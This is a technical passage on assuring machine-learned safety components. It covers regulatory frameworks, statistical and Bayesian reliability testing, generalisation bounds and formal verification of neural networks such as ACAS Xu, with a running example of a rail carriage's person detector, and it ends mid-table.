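Suppose a train builder wants to use a camera network like the carriage's to detect people on the track. Codes of practice for conventional software have the gaps already described. Comparing risks requires an older system that does much the same job under similar conditions, and there may be none. The builder would then have to estimate the risk.

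A 2015 amendment sets numerical targets for technical systems. The builder need not reduce the risk further if a failure that could directly cause a catastrophic accident happens no more than once in a billion operating hours. The limit is once in ten million hours if the accident would typically affect very few people and kill at least one. The amendment also requires the builder to control systematic faults through safety and quality processes that match the target. A network's errors are systematic faults, so the builder must still judge which processes are good enough, even with numerical targets.

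The EU's AI Act uses "equivalent" more narrowly. Article 41 lets the European Commission adopt common specifications where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. A provider who does not follow them must justify that its own technical solutions meet the Act's requirements "to a level at least equivalent thereto". "Thereto" refers to the common specifications, and the Act provides no scale for measuring the level. The equivalence requirement doesn't apply to a provider who only departs from a harmonised standard. That provider loses the legal presumption of conformity and must show directly that the system meets the Act's requirements. As adopted in 2024, the Act could cover a safety component of a machine such as the carriage, but it leaves aircraft, cars and trains mainly to their own legislation.

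### Nuclear plants in Britain

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) calls the two legs of the justification described earlier "production excellence" and "independent confidence-building measures". Production excellence covers accepted standards, a sound quality system and tests of every function. In the confidence-building measures, people independent of the supplier check the finished product and its tests.

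If assessors find a weakness in production, ONR's safety assessment principles call for compensating measures aimed at that weakness. Suppose a nuclear site wanted to use the carriage to move fuel containers. Nobody can review the network's weights line by line, which is a weakness in production. A reviewer of readable code might have noticed that the program handled dark clothes badly, so the developer might compensate by searching the training pictures for missing clothing colours and collecting more pictures of them. An independent team would still have to use its own pictures to test the finished network. If the developer also counted those tests as the compensation, both halves of the case would depend on the same results, and a flaw in those pictures would weaken both.

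This is stricter than a general claim that the new evidence is as good as the old, because the developer has to name what is missing and explain how the measure makes up for it. But this approach was designed for isolated weaknesses in a process that mostly follows the standards, and a learned component departs from them at many steps. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study the regulator commissioned, finds the principles strong but the guidance below them likely to need interpretation and further reasoning before anyone can apply it to learned components.

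In its *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), Adelard judges that AI standards are not yet mature enough to be a solid foundation for assessment, and that the nuclear industry is in the early stages of the first phase of the work. It proposes that the trust a component needs should depend on both the consequences of its failures and whether anyone would notice them. If failures have a minor effect on safety functions, the rating is low when conventional monitors can detect them and medium when they cannot. If the effect is significant, the ratings are medium and high respectively. The carriage's network would need a higher level of trust on this scale because a wrong answer of "no person" looks the same as a right one. Adelard accepts that AI may not be feasible in some safety-critical applications.

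### A class for components the standards cannot cover

In January 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the same text under the title *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report sorts AI technology into three classes according to how far existing standards can deal with it.

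Class I is for technology that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II is for technology that those standards cannot fully cover, but where engineers can identify further requirements and methods to achieve the desired properties and reduce the risk enough. In Class III, those standards do not work and no known methods can fill the gap. A single component can fall into more than one class. For example, the C++ libraries that do the network's arithmetic can be in Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be in Class II or III.

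The report combines these classes with levels that describe what the AI is used for. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the carriage.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make decisions automatically | A network that triggers the brake |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, cannot make decisions automatically | A network that reports a dirty lens |
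| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that chooses the old program's threshold |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A tool that helps design a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A planner that sends the carriage along quieter routes |
| D | Kept separate, with no effect on the safety function | A program that counts pallets |

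At level D, developers can apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards to any class, and the AI may keep learning during operation. At every other level, the AI must finish learning before use, and there is no accepted way to assure a Class III component. The carriage's network is at level A1, so the factory has to show that the trained model belongs in Class II.

To do this, TR 5469 recommends going through the three stages of acquiring data, deriving knowledge from it and producing outputs. At each stage, engineers choose the properties they want, find methods that support them and set criteria for accepting the results. For the carriage's data, the desired property might be that the pictures represent everyone who works near the rail. Engineers could count the pictures in each band of clothing brightness and require a minimum number for each. The overall argument must then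 connect these criteria to a general principle for accepting risk, such as equivalent risk (GAMAB, a French abbreviation for "globally at least as good") or risk that is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

Class II is useful because it gives substitute evidence a recognised place, but it doesn't help anyone judge that evidence. A component is in Class II if suitable methods exist, and the developer and the assessor may disagree about whether they do. The KAN article, written about a draft in 2022, makes the related criticism that the classes depend only on compliance with standards, not on the features of the technology. The usage levels likewise ignore how dangerous the system is, so a network that stops a slow trolley gets the same level as one that stops a heavy press.

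Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, doubts that TR 5469 describes AI generally enough. The report describes a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that queries it to produce, for example, a prediction. Ladkin finds that this structure does not match adaptive flight control, in which NASA used neural networks to adjust an aircraft's control commands. He also considers statistical evaluation of safety-related software controversial, which matters because the trained model is a black box that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle. Nothing in TR 5469 is mandatory, but Ladkin warns that courts may still treat it as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be done.

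ISO and IEC are now writing a successor to TR 5469, the technical specification TS 22440. Unlike TR 5469, it will contain requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry for part 1, describes these as intended for use with the applicable functional safety standards. According to BSI, the British standards body, AI experts and functional safety experts are drafting the series in a joint working group. Part 3, which gives examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, so developers cannot yet rely on a finished version.

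### The Overarching Properties

If many of a standard's objectives do not fit a learned component, one response is to replace them with a few general ones. With FAA support, a group from industry, government and NASA developed three Overarching Properties that apply to software, hardware and whole systems.

Intent means the defined behaviour is correct and complete compared with the behaviour people want. Correctness means the implementation does what the definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means any part of the implementation that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable impact. An applicant argues for all three and chooses the evidence. Structural coverage, for example, is one possible way to support the argument for innocuity, because it can reveal code that doesn't trace to any requirement.

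For the carriage, the requirement "Detect any person within three metres ahead" may be close to what people want, but intent also requires completeness, so somebody has to decide whether a person lying under a tarpaulin counts. The three-line network's weight of 0.6 is a failure of correctness. Suppose the network has also learned to lower its score whenever yellow floor tape is visible, because nobody crossed the tape in the training pictures. A reviewer would want to treat this rule as an unneeded part and ask about its impact, but it is spread over weights that the network also uses to detect people. The applicant therefore cannot show innocuity part by part and has to argue from the network's behaviour, which makes innocuity hard to separate from correctness.

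The properties do not specify how much evidence is enough. This helps a developer whose component does not fit the usual steps, but it leaves more to the assessor's judgement than a table of methods does.

### Questions for any substitute

The following questions apply to a test result, a proof or a record of training data alike.

1. Which safety property does the evidence support, and what observation would show that the property is false?
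2. Which standard step does it replace, and which faults would that step have been likely to find?
3. Could the component be dangerous even though this evidence is favourable?
4. Which version of the component, which computer and which operating conditions does it cover?
5. What has to be true for the evidence to count, and has anyone independent checked it?
6. Does it depend on the same data, tools or people as the rest of the evidence?
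7. If the developer claims equivalent risk and not equivalent confidence in the component, what keeps the rest of the system from changing?

Neuron coverage of the three-line network fails the third question, because the carriage can still hit a worker in dark grey after the network gets a perfect coverage score. Removing the barrier in the factory would fall under the last question.

A serious objection to requiring equivalent evidence is that no one has measured the benchmark, which is the confidence that standard methods give. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, consider extending the tables in IEC 61508 with measures for AI. The new measures ought to be as effective as the old ones at the same SIL, but the standards offer no metric for comparing them. If engineers applied the SIL failure targets to learned components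 instead, few would pass. SIL 4 allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands, while Adler and Klaes put the error rate of models for common classification tasks at between one in ten and one in 1,000.

The objection works against both developers and assessors. A developer's claim to match a standard method is hard to contradict when there is no figure for how well that method works. An assessor can demand a failure rate for a network, though nobody ever demanded one for conventional software. Comparing the faults that each method finds would avoid some of these problems. Engineers could plant known faults in an ordinary program and in a network's data and weights, then count how many the standard checks and their substitutes detect. This would be better than comparing the methods' reputations, but it would not give a failure rate, and the result would only be as good as the resemblance between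 planted faults and real ones.

Like Habli and colleagues, Adler and Klaes prefer to make the safety argument explicit. They warn that the unstated reasoning behind a standard may fail when a safety function is no longer simple. In an article for KAN, they recommend that regulators specify the main safety claims and leave the detailed methods open. They describe a proposal with two independent lines of argument. The first is that the developer has chosen the most effective practicable combination of measures, taking cost into account. The second uses quantitative evidence to show that those measures reduce risk enough. The first can succeed without measuring the older methods, but the second requires quantitative data on the learned component itself.

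## Statistical testing

Testers can produce the quantitative evidence that Adler and Klaes call for by running the frozen network on pictures that the developer held out of training and counting its mistakes. They only have to recognise a right answer, not read the weights or complete the specification, so the method suits a network as well as hand-written code. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 already recommends this kind of probabilistic testing, and highly recommends it for the software side of safety validation at SIL 4, although another part of the standard acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

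### The zero-failure bound

A frozen network's mistakes are systematic, but chance still comes in because nobody knows who will step in front of the carriage next, or what they will be wearing. Let *p* be the probability that the network misses the next person. If testers draw *n* people at random and independently from everyone the carriage will meet, the network detects them all with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers choose *n* so that a network with a miss rate of *p* would pass only 5% of the time:

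(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so *n* is about 3/*p*. To support a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, the network must detect 2,995 people without missing one. At 1,000 people a year, the factory would need three years to record that many.

The 5% means that a network at or above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that this network is below the limit. The test also fails many good networks. One that misses 1 person in 3,000 is three times better than the target, yet it passes only 37% of the time. To pass nine times in ten, a network must miss no more than about 1 person in 28,000.

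Testers can allow some failures if they test for longer. With up to *k* misses, they need the smallest *n* for which

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, summing from *i* = 0 to *k*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people out of *n*. For the same target of 1 in 1,000, one miss raises the requirement to about 4,700 people, two misses to 6,300 and ten to 17,000.

Testers have to choose *k*, the number of misses allowed, in advance. Suppose they plan for no misses in 2,995 people, see one, and carry on to 4,700 in the hope of seeing no more. A network exactly at the limit then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Repeated attempts raise the chance of a false pass further. If a developer submits 14 different networks, all exactly at the limit, to separate tests of this kind, the chance that at least one will pass is slightly over 50%.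 Reusing the same held-out pictures is no better, because a developer who retrains after looking at the mistakes is using the test data to guide training.

### Targets within and beyond reach

The carriage needs a miss rate lower than 1 in 1,000. Its SIL 2 limit is one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years. If 1,000 people a year step in front of it, the limit allows one miss in 114,000 people, even with the whole allowance assigned to the network and none to the camera or the brakes. Demonstrating that rate in a test with no misses would take 342,000 people.

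For a car that must have no more than one collision per 3.85 million km, the bound is about 11.6 million km without a collision. Twenty test cars each covering 100,000 km a year would finish in just under six years if the software did not change. For one failure in a billion hours, a common limit for catastrophic failures in aircraft, the bound is three billion hours, or about 342,000 years.

Two papers from 1993 are the classic accounts of this limit. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system required to have at most a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. If the system only just met that target, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure when running one copy, or 114 years when running 10,000.

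They also considered whether testers could take a shortcut by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On that trend, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last of these faults would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why such trends flatten out. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less. They add that a repair may introduce a new fault, with no limit on how serious that fault could be. This is a greater worry when the repair means retraining a network.

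Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives inputs rarely but testers can run each one quickly, even extreme targets become feasible to test. With one input a month and a tenth of a second to test each, the million years shrink to 16 days. The carriage is partly in this position. A computer that spends a tenth of a second on each person could test one picture each of 342,000 people overnight. However, finding that many people would take one factory 342 years, and a hundred similar factories more than three years.

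In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on the debate, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) similarly observed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging whether an answer is right had become more important. They also objected to readers who attributed fixed limits to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They argued that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available.

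### What prior knowledge adds

Bayesian inference takes into account what engineers knew before the test, which the zero-failure bound leaves out. An assessor starts with a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper shows how little a test adds when the prior is weak. An observer who starts out ignorant and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. To give even odds on a million hours after the same test, the observer must have believed before the test that the program could run for close to a million hours without failure.

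Assessors may have grounds for saying "we are 90% sure that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000", but they don't know enough to specify a full prior distribution. If they pick one for convenience, it adds assumptions that can make the result too optimistic. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring only the partial statement. It then finds, among all the priors that fit the statement, the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

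Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out that prior for a claim that the failure rate is below *p*. Suppose the assessor has confidence *θ* that the rate is no higher than a stricter goal *ε*. If no failures occur, the worst case puts all of *θ* exactly at *ε* and the rest at *p*, because unreliable systems are hardest to expose when they are only just too unreliable. After *n* successes, the confidence in the claim is at least

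*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

For the carriage, let *p* be 1 in 1,000 and *ε* be 1 in 10,000. An assessor who is 90% sure of the goal reaches 95% confidence after 830 people without a miss, compared with 2,995 for the classical test. One who is 10% sure needs 5,710. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for fatal accidents with self-driving cars, where the classical test takes 275 million miles, compared with 69 million with a strong prior and 476 million with a weak one. No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has given no reason to expect anything better.

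The saving therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers have verified by conventional means, but that supports confidence in the whole vehicle, not in the network alone. A developer might instead cite a good record. Littlewood and Strigini's paper gives a formula by which an observer who started with no opinion of a method and saw it succeed in all *n* of *n* projects should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight earlier networks would justify 90% if all eight had met the goal and resembled the new one. But someone would first have to establish that each of the eight missed fewer than 1 person in 10,000, which takes a longer test than the one the developer hopes to shorten.

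Failures reduce an assessor's confidence, and a log that omits details about them can lead the assessor to underestimate the reduction. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. If there are no failures, it makes no difference whether the log distinguishes the two types. After a single failure of unrecorded type, a limited number of further successes can restore the lost confidence. But if the log gives the type, and the assessor's evidence doesn't rule out that a good monitor would practically never fail in that way, then in the worst case the failure is strong evidence of a bad monitor, and no number of successes restores the confidence. Evidence that each type of failure has some minimum rate makes recovery possible again,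 though in one of the paper's cases it takes about a thousand times as many successes as the less detailed log suggests.

A reliability assessment is therefore conservative only for a particular claim and a particular model of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the most cautious prior for one question can be too optimistic for another, such as how likely the system is to handle the next 1,000 demands without a failure.

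### From a system target to an error rate for the model

Safety targets apply to whole functions, while developers measure networks image by image. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to relate the two. The example is a system that alerts the pilots of an aircraft on the ground if they approach a restricted area, using a network to detect "No Entry" signs in images from a forward camera.

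The pilots are still the main safeguard, so the safety assessment rates a missing or false alert as minor and allows one per thousand flight hours. A fault tree, which divides this allowance among the possible causes, gives the network 4 failures in 10,000 flights. Pai halves this because an aircraft encounters two such signs on an average flight. The network may therefore fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

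The system takes 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. It fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If each image has the same miss probability *q*, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

Σ C(12, *i*) *q*ⁱ (1 − *q*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summing from *i* = 7 to 12

The failure probability equals 2 in 10,000 when *q* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which lowers the failure probability to about 0.5 in 10,000. To meet the demanding system target, a network therefore has to miss no more than one image in ten, which many networks could achieve.

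Almost all of that relief comes from assuming that misses are independent from one image to the next. Twelve images taken within seconds show the same sign in the same light, so a network that misses it once will probably miss it again. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it in every image. These signs alone cause 10 failures per 10,000 signs, five times the allowance, but they raise the miss rate per image by only 0.1 percentage points.

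Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but says the assumption serves only to set the requirements. Engineers must then verify those requirements, including the original limit of 2 in 10,000, with realistic sequences. This is a fair answer, but it makes a miss rate of 0.1 a design target, not evidence that the system is safe enough. To verify the original limit, testers would need about 15,000 separate approaches to a sign without a failure.

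### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits how far a network's true error rate can be from the rate that developers measured. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of pictures. If testers measure an error rate on *n* independent samples, the probability that it differs from the true rate by more than *t* is at most

2 e^(−2*nt*²)

The measured rate may be 0.1, and the true rate must stay below 0.124. Pai sets *t* to 0.012, half the difference between the two rates, and accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. The formula then requires 26,393 independent images.

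Hoeffding's inequality holds for every distribution, so it is often loose. Pai expects that other methods would need fewer samples, and the usual normal approximation gives about 6,800. The inequality is loosest at very low error rates, which matter most for safety. If a network makes no mistakes in the test, showing with 95% confidence that its true miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 1.5 million samples with Hoeffding's inequality and 2,995 with the zero-failure bound.

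Both bounds require that the network was fixed before anyone drew the samples. Pai suggests using the same calculation to size the training set, but that does not follow, because training chooses the network to suit those very pictures. A bound based on training data has to hold for every network that training could have produced. If there are *H* of them, the simplest version is

*t* = √[(ln *H* + ln(2/*δ*)) / 2*n*]

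where *δ* is the accepted chance of being wrong. A network with a million weights, each stored as one of 256 values, has 256 to the power of a million possible versions, so ln *H* is about 5.5 million. With a million training pictures, *t* comes to about 1.7. The true error rate is then within 170 percentage points of the training error, which everyone knew already. To bring *t* down to 0.012, the developer would need about 19 billion independent pictures.

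Some tighter bounds use the fact that engineers can heavily compress many trained networks, which shrinks the set of candidates. A few give error bounds below 100% for real image networks, but these are still far above the error the same networks show on held-out images, and even further above any safety target. For a finished network, a fresh test set gives a much stronger guarantee with much less data. Bounds based on training are more useful for studying why networks generalise.

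### Near misses and extreme values

A pass-or-fail test has the same result whether a carriage stops two metres or two centimetres from a worker. Salako and Muhammad list near misses among the information their model leaves out. Extreme value theory can use near misses. Hydrologists use this branch of statistics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a few decades of records.

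Its central result is that, for a wide range of quantities, values beyond a high threshold follow roughly the same family of curves. Suppose testers set the threshold at 50 cm and let *Y* be how far the carriage intrudes into the last 50 cm before a person. Then

P(*Y* > *y*) = (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

where *σ* sets the scale and *ξ* the shape. If *ξ* is zero, the curve becomes e^(−*y*/*σ*). If it is positive, large intrusions are more common, and if it is negative there is a maximum that *Y* never exceeds. A collision corresponds to *y* = 50.

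Imagine 10,000 crossings without a collision. In 200 of them the carriage came closer than 50 cm, and on those occasions it went 8 cm into the zone on average. Several curves have that same average:

| *ξ* | *σ* (cm) | Estimated chance of a collision per crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 1 in 9,800 |
| 0 | 8.0 | 1 in 26,000 |
| −0.1 | 8.8 | 1 in 220,000 |
| −0.2 | 9.6 | None, because the maximum intrusion is 48 cm |

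The zero-failure bound supports only 1 in 3,300 from the same crossings. The apparent gain from using the near misses is uncertain, because with 200 of them the standard error of *ξ* is about 0.07. With an error that large, the data barely distinguish the first three rows, whose estimates differ by a factor of more than 20.

This method has a more basic problem when applied to a learned component. The curve describes a carriage that detects people and brakes more or less late. When the network fails to detect a worker in dark grey, the carriage does not brake at all, and the 200 late stops contain no information about how often that happens. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that software failures come from specific combinations of events rather than too much of some identifiable stress, so engineers cannot extrapolate them as they would the load on a beam. Extreme value theory is more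 promising for a quantity that changes smoothly up to the point of failure, such as braking distance or an error in estimated position.

### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that testers sample from the conditions of use. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, expresses the true failure rate as a sum over inputs, each weighted by how often it occurs, and notes that nobody can fully know those weights for a complex environment. Small errors in the weights can change the estimated failure rate a great deal. Suppose the network misses 1 person in 10,000 by day and 1 in 200 at night. If 5% of the test pictures come from the night shift, the average miss rate is about 1 in 2,900, and the network has a better than one-in-three chance of passing the test for a miss rate of 1 in 1,000. If 30% of real crossings happen at night, the true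 miss rate is about 1 in 640.

Burton recommends that testers deliberately include edge cases, which is a good way to find faults but distorts the average failure rate. Testers therefore have to weight the results by how common each case is, or estimate the rate from a separate random sample. Staged crossings also distort the estimate. The factory could film 2,995 of them in a week by asking office staff to walk across the rail, but the sample would include nobody carrying a ladder or kneeling to fix a bolt.

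Independence fails most easily with video. If a camera takes 30 frames of each crossing and the results within a crossing have a correlation of 0.9, then 3,000 frames from 100 crossings provide only about as much information as 110 independent frames. The standard correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of frames per crossing and *ρ* is the correlation. Counting crossings instead of frames removes most of this error, but crossings by the same 40 employees in the same overalls are still similar to each other.

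Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who is 75% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000, the limit for SIL 4. If the assessor even slightly suspects that the test results are positively correlated, failure-free tests raise confidence in that claim at first, but after a very long run, further failure-free tests reduce it.

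Confidence can fall as failure-free tests accumulate because a long run without failures has two possible explanations: the system is reliable, or the tests are not revealing its failures. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing a million independent tests. But if the tests are all easy in the same way, or the checking program overlooks failures, a million passes would be unsurprising. If the program might contain no faults, confidence levels off instead of falling. With a 70% belief that the program is perfect and a 10% suspicion that the tests are correlated, the formula gives a ceiling of about 87.5%. Nobody expects a person detector to be perfect, so its assessors face the decline and would do better to check the tests than to run more of them.

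Labelling errors can hide a network's failures. Suppose labellers overlook one person in 500, usually somebody in dark grey against a grey floor, and the network misses the same people. Its answers match the labels, so the test records no failures, though the true miss rate is twice the limit of 1 in 1,000. Engineers can adjust a score for labelling errors, but only after measuring those errors on a carefully checked sample. Records from actual use have another problem, which Salako and Muhammad describe for vehicle monitors. Once a monitor has intervened, nobody can see what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to simulate it, and the simulation may be wrong.

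A test result also loses value when something changes, such as the lighting, the uniforms or the network itself. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old evidence still counts for a new software version. In their example, the old version has covered 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to support the claim. An assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse needs another 19 million miles from it. One who is 80% sure needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from scratch. The new version can need more miles because the assessor was 90% sure that the old one met a much stricter goal, but has only the weaker belief that the new one is no worse than its predecessor.

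Finally, the average miss rate can meet its target while a small group remains in danger. Suppose 2% of the people who cross the rail wear dark grey and the network misses 4% of them. They add 0.8 misses per 1,000 people to the average, so the network meets a target of 1 in 1,000 if it rarely misses anyone else. If a worker wears dark grey every day and crosses once a week, the network will miss them about twice a year on average.

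Testers can set a target for each group, but this requires more test subjects. To support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 separately for 20 groups, they need 2,995 people from each, or about 60,000 in all. If they also want to keep the risk of wrongly passing at least one group at 5%, they have to test each group at 99.75% confidence, which takes about 6,000 people per group, or 120,000 in all. They also have to know which groups to list, and they may overlook a relevant characteristic such as clothing brightness.

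## Mathematical proof about a trained network

A proof can cover inputs that testers didn't think to include, such as images of people they never photographed. Engineers specify a region of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that every input in the region leads to an output in the set. The verifier analyzes the network's arithmetic instead of running examples, so the region can contain infinitely many inputs.

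Suppose engineers require the carriage's three-line network to give a score above 0.2 whenever a spot's brightness differs from the floor's by at least 0.25. If the spot is brighter than the floor, the score equals the difference, so it is at least 0.25. If the spot is darker, the score is 0.6 times the difference, so it can be as low as 0.15. A verifier could report a spot of brightness 0.25 on a floor of brightness 0.5 as a counterexample, which is the case of the worker in dark grey whom the coverage tests missed. Once the developer corrects the 0.6 weight to 1, the same two steps prove the property for every pair of brightnesses.

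### Bounds and cases

Most proofs take more work because the units of a network interact. Consider a network whose inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ both lie between 0 and 1:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Suppose *y* must never exceed 1.2. The quickest method is bound propagation, in which the verifier calculates the range of each unit from the ranges of the units before it. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of *h*₂, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit, because the method treats the ranges of *h*₁ and *h*₂ as independent. The two units can't both reach 1 at once, since *h*₁ does so only when *x*₂ is 0 and *h*₂ only when *x*₂ is 1.

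Stronger tools bound each unit by a formula instead of a number. For any *z* between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2, the straight line that joins the two ends of the curve. Applying this to both units gives

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 = *x*₁ + 1/2

Now *x*₂ cancels out, and *y* is at most 1.5.

To do better, the verifier splits the problem into cases. Each unit is either zero or equal to the expression inside its brackets, which makes four combinations:

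| Case | Formula for *y* | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ ≤ *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ > *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 1 | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 1 |
| *x*₁ ≤ *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 1 | *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 | 1 |
| *x*₁ > *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 1 | 2*x*₁ − 1 | 1 |

So *y* is at most 1, and the limit of 1.2 holds. The verifier could also have divided the range of *x*₂ into ten equal strips and applied simple ranges to each. This gives a bound of 1.1, which is also within the limit. Splitting the input region this way works well for a handful of inputs, but an image has far too many pixels.

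The number of cases doubles with every unit, so 300 units produce about 10⁹⁰ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. Their exact solver extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. The solver searches for an input that violates the property, temporarily lets some units hold inconsistent values, and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only after repeated repairs. Each split tightens the bounds on other units, and splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

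The best current verifiers use branch and bound. They quickly compute bounds on the network's output over the whole input region, split the region only where the bounds are too loose, and discard each part once its bound is tight enough to prove the property. The result is a proof, a counterexample, or no answer within the time limit.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested their solver on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original design stored its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, and engineers worried that certified avionics hardware could not hold it. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 units in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and its five outputs are scores for "clear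 of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right.

Earlier certification work had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out a bad output in an encounter that was not simulated. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten properties and tried to prove that the networks satisfied them. One was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead under certain conditions. Across the networks, they obtained 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts. Proving one property for 41 networks took about four and a half days of computing.

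In one counterexample, a network gave advice that disagreed with the table when the vertical separation was large. Simulations had already suggested this problem, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The other 35 counterexamples violated a property that "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The researchers decided this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The fault was in the property, even though experts had written it and it involved only a few physical quantities.

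A proof about one piece of advice also establishes little about a whole encounter, because each turn changes the network's next inputs. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) applied verification to this closed loop, working backwards through the aircraft's possible states, and found that the compressed networks were unsafe. The networks could satisfy most of the ten properties and still allow an unsafe sequence of advice.

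Researchers later built simpler open-source versions, HCAS for horizontal manoeuvres and VCAS for vertical ones, and proved closed-loop avoidance properties for them. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes how this line of work contributed to certification. An earlier study of ACAS Xu divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and tested whether the network's possible advice in each box agreed with the table. It used quick bounds first, then exact solvers for the remaining boxes. Any box without a proof went into a small backup table, which the system checks before using the network.

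Other researchers turned this into a certification argument within the aerospace standards committees' framework. If the lookup table is the specification, a system that provably agrees with it has passed exhaustive requirements-based verification. This closes the gap left by a missing specification, but only because engineers already had a table they trusted. The box study was also limited to fixed speeds and to aircraft with no time left before they lost vertical separation. The 2026 grid check of HCAS and VCAS covers every time value in its tables but, unlike the box study, leaves out the inputs between grid points.

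### What verifiers can handle now

Every year, researchers compare their tools in a competition on shared problems and hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists results for 13 tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

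Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They found that 139 hold and 47 do not. The other benchmarks give an idea of which networks and properties are within reach:

| Network | Property | Best result |
|---|---|---|
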